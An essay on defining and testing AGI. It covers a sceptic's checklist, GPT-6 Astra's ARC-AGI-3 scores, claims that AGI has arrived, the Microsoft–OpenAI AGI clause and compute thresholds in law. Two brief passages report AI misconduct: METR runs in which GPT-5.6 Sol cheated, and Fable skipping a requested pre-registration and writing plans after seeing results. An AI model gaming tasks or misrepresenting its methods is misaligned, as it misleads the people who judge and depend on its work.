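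3. *Learning during the test.* Some tasks should require the system to learn something that did not exist when the team built it. This is the closest item to Chollet's definition of intelligence. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who commented on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, wanted to see a history of how a system had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that a team could build in the finished skills and have the program reveal them gradually. With material that is really new, this trick doesn't work.

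4. *No task-specific engineering.* The team should not change the system, or the software around it, for particular tasks. Otherwise some of the intelligence on display belongs to the engineers. An outsider needs to inspect the system to check this, because a big switch statement may look general from the outside.

5. *Human comparison under equal conditions.* People should try the same tasks with the same instructions, tools and time. Without this, nobody knows whether a score of 70% is impressive.

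6. *Reported failures and costs.* The team should say how many attempts it made and what they cost. Suppose a robot makes coffee successfully one time in ten. If the team films twenty attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, and that one could make a very persuasive video.

7. *Independent repetition.* Another group should be able to run the test with new tasks and get similar results. This protects against fraud, hidden helpers and luck.

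Deep Blue's 1997 match does badly on this list as a demonstration of general intelligence.

| Item | Deep Blue | Does the item need a definition of AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Partly. Many positions were new, but its builders had prepared for chess for years. | No |
| Breadth | No. It played one game. | Yes |
| Learning during the test | No. Its engineers adjusted it between games. | No |
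| No task-specific engineering | No. Even the chips were for chess. | No |
| Equal human comparison | Partly. Both sides had the same rules and clock, but Kasparov could not study Deep Blue's earlier games as its team had studied his. | Partly |
| Failures and costs | Partly. The public saw the game it lost, but IBM released its logs only later. | No |
| Independent repetition | No. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine. | No |

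The match was much better evidence that a machine could beat the world champion at chess. That claim did not depend on breadth or learning, and using special chips did not weaken it. The result still needed to be repeated, and other teams later repeated it. For example, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

To test breadth, the organisers need a definition of AGI that tells them which range of tasks to draw from. If AGI includes physical work, a test made up entirely of office jobs is too narrow, however many jobs it contains. For the human comparison, they have to choose which people to use, but they can then test that group under the same conditions as the machine without deciding what AGI is.

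Judging the other five items requires only knowing what the tasks are. Some cases will be borderline, particularly those about engineering, because a team might train its system on a million examples of office work without knowing which office jobs the judges will choose. The sceptic and the team can agree beforehand how much such training to allow. They could then check whether a machine had learned forty unfamiliar office jobs as quickly and as well as trained clerks, even if they disagreed about whether to call it AGI.

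## Do the systems of 2025 and 2026 provide that demonstration?

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 could solve new problems in fields from mathematics to law, and called it an early, incomplete version of AGI. Most readers accepted their account of what the model had done but disagreed about whether that made it an early version of AGI.

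### Passing for human

In the Turing test that Jones and Bergen published in 2025, each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was prompted to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the same persona. GPT-4o scored 21%, slightly below ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns people's statements back into questions.

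The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model better at reasoning. Judges who could not tell the machine from the person would have picked the machine as the human half the time, but they picked it 73% of the time. They must have had a mistaken idea of how people type, and GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than the people did.

### The claim in *Nature*

In February 2026, four academics argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two researchers who study language models, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test). Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers:

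1. *Turing-test level:* basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. *Expert level:* gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. *Superhuman level:* revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say the best language models reach the first two tiers. They don't think general intelligence can require the third, since hardly any humans reach it. It also can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual person has either.

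*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes writers who admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. They think we should judge a machine's intelligence by what it says and does, as we do with other people.

Chen and his co-authors answer some objections too quickly. Critics point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but it will not persuade anyone who accepts Chollet's definition, on which the faster learner is more intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, pointed out that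 Chen and his co-authors define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then treat the demand for physical skills as a bias towards humans, even though their own definition already uses humans as the standard.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented there, rejected the reliance on behaviour. In principle, a big enough look-up table could give a good answer to anything a person might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He concluded that how a machine produces its answers matters as well as what they are. His example works against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it is less useful against treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build such a table, and a program that had only stored answers would fail on questions its builders had not foreseen.

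Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also objects to treating people and language models as two similar black boxes. We do not fully understand how human minds work, but we know that language models run on statistical prediction of the next piece of text. He considers this enough to explain what they do without adding intelligence. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that the known mechanism could not fully account for the behaviour. No machine could meet this standard unless its makers failed to understand it. Applied to people, the same standard would deny them intelligence if neuroscientists ever fully explained their behaviour.

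Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument in the *Nature* comment to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of what it does. People who reject functionalism could accept every test result in the comment and still reject its conclusion.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more from evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Like Ng, they warn that companies train models with the benchmarks in mind, so high scores may not carry over to slightly different problems. They also say that current systems struggle with long projects and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. In one study they cite, people and language models often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while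 the models gave confident answers.

They accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of the older standard. That definition sets no threshold for human-level intelligence, so it can't be used to show that current systems fall short of one. They also ask for evidence that the systems can adapt to unfamiliar problems. This request is more useful, and researchers already had a test designed to provide such evidence.

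### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the series of tests that Chollet began, and released the third, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try things out, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how efficiently it plays compared with that baseline.

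ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The human baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize used its standard harness for that test, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a *provider adapter*, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

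| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines that could finish a game to still need more exploration than people. Astra made up a compact code for each game and used it to note where objects were and in what order to move them.

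It is strong evidence that Astra can learn some new things quickly. But ARC Prize counts only the actions taken in the game, not the enormous amount of training beforehand. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher interviewed in Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first.

### Which score describes Astra?

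OpenAI cited the 99.9% in its launch announcement and said Astra had reached the ceiling of the test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. It adds that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

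OpenAI had argued for different settings in July, while investigating Sol's low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

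A person playing this way would forget everything after each move and have only a page of notes to rely on. None of ARC Prize's human testers had to do that, so the adapter probably gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same minimal software, and it also tests how well a model selects what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

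In the table, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning when it used the standard harness. This suggests that note-taking matters a lot. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its reasoning into its notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, and it needs an experimental test before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI's adapter does not look like task-specific engineering, since any developer can use the same features for unrelated work. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. To judge whether that harness was task-specific, we would have to know how far Nvidia had adapted it to these games. ARC Prize also tried a set-up in which Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote three separate programs to find a route, handle combat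 and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with those words. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Earlier in the year, he had said he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World quotes him as expecting AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven.

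Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Huang had said the same thing twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March, he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, and said an AI agent might do it with an app that went viral and then faded. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His September post did not mention this definition.

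ARC Prize considered Astra a major step but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

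Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thought ARC-AGI-3 measured only one part of intelligence and doubted that any single test could measure all of it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney did not believe Astra was AGI, because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it against. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unsupported, but it doesn't support the claim that Astra is not AGI either.

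Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". But in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying that multiple reports suggested the model was a genuine advance. Marcus judged the claim by ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had chosen for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

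Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he also helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The charge is a little unfair, since Marcus did not invent the ten tasks in response to Astra. But very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which is one of the tasks, and a machine could fail several of them while matching most people at most things.

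The AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, checked the claims against tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including Turing's game, the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks from Marcus's bet. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. For Turing's game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It gives the same answer for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

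The AGI Society also lists scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating work. It warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A few days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof.

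### Has there been a Sputnik moment?

Investors did not treat the launch as the arrival of AGI. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, while shares of CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Share prices are hard to interpret, so the economist Basil Halperin prefers real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, these should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. They hardly moved when Astra was released. In another study, long-term government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases, which may mean investors had hoped for more.

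But Goertzel wanted his Sputnik moment to attract funding, and the funding had already arrived. Nvidia's revenue was $96 billion in the quarter before Huang's post. A long series of products, rather than a single launch, seems to have convinced investors that general-purpose AI was worth funding. Goertzel himself was not very impressed with Astra. He told Musser that it did his work faster but did nothing he could not have done, and that it lacked a creative spark.

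### Longer and more open-ended work

Performance on a game that ends after a few levels is weak evidence of performance on work that takes weeks and has no clear score. METR has tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, and got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so if time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring method makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

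In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected the results. The agents seem to have been weak at judging what makes a good research result rather than at carrying out the steps. However, there were only two case studies, and researchers might be hard to please when a machine answers their own question.

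Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, got somewhat better results from a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few lights into a games console. It read the code of two existing programs to figure out how to control the keys, and wrote six games that worked on the first attempt.

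He also asked Fable to find an unsolved problem in his field and write a research paper about it. It found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later business activity did not change comparably, which suggests that many of the extra companies were not doing much. Nobody has fully checked these findings. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had asked it to register its methods publicly before starting, but it did not, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

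Fable also designed a business that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming public works. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He did not launch the business, so we do not know whether Fable could have run it. In another project, Fable's first version of a literature website was accurate but dull, and it did not identify the problem until he complained.

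### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls the proof machine-verified, meaning a program has checked each logical step. Such a check leaves little room for error if the formal version of the hypothesis matches the original, but it doesn't show how much of the proof came from Alpöge and how much from Claude. The article adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in recent work of this kind.

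Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not name the model or give specific evidence. The Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, considers the proof harder than anything people have achieved in almost any other field. He argues that a lack of raw intelligence can therefore no longer be what holds AI back elsewhere.

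Newell and his colleagues said something similar about chess in 1958. Wang's case is stronger, because Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for writing, programming and business plans. But he assumes that difficulty for people is a good guide to difficulty for machines. One reason to doubt this is that real systems can fail at tasks people find easy while doing well at harder ones.

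Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk with examples of that jaggedness. *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (NDTV, 2026) quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that those teenagers had already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were carrying paying passengers.

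### Astra and the checklist

ARC-AGI-3 is the most carefully controlled of these demonstrations, so it is the best one to hold against the sceptic's checklist.

| Item | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Mostly. ARC Prize does not publish the games it used, but OpenAI could study 25 public ones of the same kind. |
| Breadth | No. All the tasks are small games with fixed rules. |
| Learning during the test | Yes, within each game. |
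| No task-specific engineering | Probably. The adapter uses general features, but outsiders would have to inspect the training as well. |
| Equal human comparison | Partly. People played the same games, but they saw pictures, whereas the model received text. |
| Failures and costs | Yes. ARC Prize published scores and costs at every level of effort, from about $17,000 to $49,000 a run. |
| Independent repetition | Partly. ARC Prize ran the test itself, but a second group with new games would be a stronger check. |

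Astra does far better than Deep Blue did, and a careful sceptic should accept that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as most people. Breadth is the main thing missing. OpenAI's other results cover many kinds of work, but the company chose which ones to publish, and TNW reports that OpenAI later changed five figures in its launch post. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than its predecessor on long projects and factual accuracy but worse on banking support and scientific programming.

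Mollick's experiments are more varied, and he chose the tasks himself. But he ran only a few, he was the main judge, and no human expert tried the same tasks under the same conditions. None of these demonstrations comes close to the breadth of the checklist, so they give the sceptic neither proof of general intelligence nor a clear failure.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

Walsh and Brockman disagree partly about facts. Anyone with access to Astra can look for simple things that an eight-year-old can do and it cannot, and Walsh may turn out to be wrong. Whether Fable can run a business for a year is also a factual question, though Mollick stopped before finding the answer. Others could also work out how much Claude contributed to the Riemann proof if Anthropic publishes enough of the working.

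LeCun and Musk could agree about all of that and still disagree about superintelligence, because Musk judges AI by the hardest thing it has done and LeCun judges it by easy things it can't do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that we got AGI when machines began to have language. Astra's successes or failures could not change his mind about that, because he separates generality from the level of intelligence. He counts a language model that does many things badly as general, but not a calculator. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* comment, also draws a distinction, concluding that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another.

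People often disagree about both what current models can do and what AGI requires. In the autumn of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists what he had said was missing, including the ability to keep learning from experience and more consistent reasoning. How well current models do these things is a factual question, but whether AGI has to do them depends on the definition. A model that could handle almost any task on a computer would meet Brockman's earlier description even if it remembered none of those tasks the next day.

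## When does a precise definition become necessary?

In 2026, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that the term "AGI" had once been useful but had become misleading.

### The argument from distance

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI programs filtered spam or recognised postcodes, and every version of AGI was a long way off. Listeners only needed a rough idea of which direction a speaker had in mind, and the word gave them that. She thinks today's best systems are inside the cloud, so they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. One person may now use "AGI" for OpenAI's o3 model with a few tools, another for an AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

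Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares discussing human-level AI without a precise definition to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region's borders are vague, but they matter only on arrival. For most of the drive, two passengers who disagree about whether Santa Cruz is in the Bay Area can still agree on the route and roughly how far they have to go.

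A loose definition is enough only if the dates when AI would meet different definitions are close together compared with the time left until then. Uneven capabilities spread those dates out, because a system meets a definition only when it gains the last ability that the definition requires. These invented dates show when machines might match people at four abilities.

| Ability | Smooth progress | Jagged progress |
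|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 2029 | 2023 |
| Programming | 2030 | 2026 |
| Learning on the job | 2030 | 2032 |
| Household repairs | 2031 | 2045 |

With smooth progress, machines would meet a definition requiring conversation and programming in 2030, and one requiring all four abilities in 2031. With jagged progress, they would meet the first in 2026 and the second in 2045. Toner says it used to seem possible that AI would improve smoothly, for example from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, in which case the choice of definition would hardly have mattered.

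### Does disagreement mean that AGI is near?

Irving's comparison suggests that people argue about the borders of AGI because they have nearly reached it. But people also argue about what a perfect society would be like, and that isn't taken as a sign that one is near. Hayes, Uther and Bundy objected to "human-level" more than a decade ago, when no system was close, so perhaps the concept was confused all along.

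The number of definitions doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because there were already plenty when AI was much weaker. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Someone who applied all seventy to the best program of 2007 would probably have concluded almost every time that it didn't match a human. Now the definitions lead to different conclusions about real systems. We would expect this change if the concept has clear cases and a vague border. If the concept were hopelessly confused, people should have disagreed about the easy cases too, but hardly anyone thought a backgammon program was AGI.

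Driving north from Los Angeles brings you closer to the Bay Area wherever you draw its borders. Similarly, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 at most of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, so a good deal of progress counts towards several definitions of AGI at once. But some people include consciousness in AGI, and nobody knows whether better exam results bring a machine any closer to being conscious, so the same progress may not count towards their definition.

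Later evidence could show more clearly whether people disagree because "human-level" has a vague boundary. If that is the reason, the disagreement should fade once machines can do everything people can. If it continues, people were probably arguing about something other than ability.

For definitions based on what a machine can do, the evidence so far fits fairly well with AGI having a vague border. This doesn't mean that AGI is near under every definition, since the last definition could be met decades after the first.

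### The contract that depended on AGI

A vague definition of AGI causes more trouble when someone has to decide whether a company has achieved it. In 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

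The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used almost the same loose definition as OpenAI's charter, based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), even though it stood to gain from the decision.

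In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's summary, the definition based on work still applied alongside this condition.

The profit figure made the question much easier to decide, because OpenAI and Microsoft could check profits in the accounts even if they disagreed about whether a chatbot outperforms a lawyer. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it would have found it hard to declare AGI early. The condition was still not completely clear, because the reported wording required the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI might therefore have claimed AGI based on a forecast that Microsoft disputed.

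But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A program that only chose advertisements could in principle earn $100 billion, while a machine that could do any job might earn very little if rivals sold similar machines cheaply.

The number seems to have come from what OpenAI owed its investors. California Insider describes a memo from January 2023 that gave Microsoft a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. The target was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI met it. After four increases, it would be 92 × 1.2⁴, or about $191 billion. If the threshold for AGI rose with this target, the same machine would have been further from AGI every year. The condition made sense as a contract term because it protected investors from losing their rights before they had been paid, but it had little to do with what the machine could do.

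The companies later disagreed about how close AGI was. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a benchmark was reachable. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In the announcement, Microsoft did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would use.

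The new agreement also made less depend on the panel's verdict, and the companies went further in April 2026.

| Microsoft's benefit | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for models and products | Until 2032, even after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
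| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | Ended |

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder concluded that the clause was gone. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms do not give the companies' reasons for the change or specify whether the panel still has a role.

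Checking whether 2030 has arrived or whether payments have reached a fixed total doesn't require a definition of AGI. None of the terms published in April depended on whether Brockman was right when he welcomed everyone to the AGI era that September.

### What laws measure instead

Lawmakers have mostly regulated things that are easier to measure than AGI, which lets them avoid defining it. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "general-purpose AI models", which it describes loosely as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

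A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of pieces of text it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that processes 15 trillion pieces takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. With 20 trillion pieces it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the line. By contrast, nobody can give a model an AGI test before it exists.

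Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below a threshold of 10²⁵.

A limit on training also doesn't cover the computing power a model uses afterwards. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that o3 cost about $30 per ARC-AGI puzzle in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in another, but a law based on training would treat the two modes identically.

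The European law provides ways to correct some of these errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not one. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the main definitions.

SB 53 also defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as a model giving expert-level help with making weapons or escaping its developer's control. A court could apply this definition without hearing evidence about what intelligence is.

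### Named dangers

AI companies' safety frameworks also name particular dangers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Whether a model has reached that level is hard to measure, but it is a much narrower question than whether the model is AGI.

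A more specific definition still leaves open who applies it. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI's leaders make the final decision under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also judges its own models, although its current policy adds risk reports, a public record of changes, and a goal of outside review.

A safety rule can often use a cruder line than a contract can, because its two possible mistakes have such different costs. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a missed danger costs M, and the chance that a model is dangerous is p. Taking precautions is worthwhile if

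p > F / (F + M)

If missing the danger would be nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the company should take precautions whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. In a contract dispute where a wrong ruling would cost either side the same amount, the threshold is 50%. A rough measure that often gives false alarms may therefore be good enough for a safety rule but not for deciding when Microsoft loses its rights.

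### Agreements about superintelligence

Toner suggests "superintelligence" as a replacement for AGI when people want to refer loosely to AI far beyond what we have. She admits that this term is vague too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to indicate a useful direction. One reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing.

Governments began using the word "superintelligence" in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies can put these in place, and we can check whether they have appointed an auditor, even if the accord doesn't define superintelligence. Without a definition, though, the auditor would find it harder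 to certify that a company was ready for superintelligence, and might check only the paperwork.

In the same month, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to Reuters. Two governments can start talking without a shared definition, and the vagueness may even help if each can use the name it prefers. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. For that, they most need to define "incident", because each side has to know which events to report.

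An undefined term would become a serious problem if a later agreement required countries to stop, share or inspect something once they had superintelligence. Less than two months after the accord, Musk was already claiming that superintelligence had arrived. Such an agreement could run into the same trouble as Microsoft's contract, with much more at stake and no simple way to replace the term with a date.

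### Define AGI better, or stop aiming for it?

Aguilera Briones proposes that we agree on a definition and a way of applying it before anyone judges a claim that AGI has arrived. The proposal covers only claims and rules that use the term, so researchers can study whether a model deceives people without first deciding whether it is AGI. It gives definitions a high, partial or low mark on each of five qualities:

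1. People can turn it into a test with an agreed result.
2. It requires breadth across different fields.
3. It makes clear whether the system has to act independently.
4. It specifies what the system is compared with, such as an average adult or an expert.
5. Results remain comparable over time.

OpenAI's charter definition gets a partial mark on all five. Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues get the best marks, but neither scores high on all five. A separate review covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who gives it, whether outsiders can check it and who can change the rules. Applied to the original Microsoft contract, this review would have immediately shown the problem of OpenAI judging its own claim.

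Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a definition has to meet different requirements in other uses. A term used only as shared vocabulary can be vague, a forecaster needs one connected to measurable trends, and false alarms are acceptable in a safety rule. The marks apply only to definitions used for public yes-or-no rulings.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead, chosen by a wider range of people, including those the technology affects. They say the term creates an "illusion of consensus", because people who pursue AGI seem to share a goal when they may want quite different things. It also lets researchers put off deciding which kinds of generality are useful and for whom. Similarly, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that existing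 systems are useful in many ways and that he doesn't think it matters whether they are generally intelligent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better might avoid some of the problems. However, they argue that people often want AGI as a goal because it promises to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word "AGI" attracts too much hype for a careful definition alone to control.

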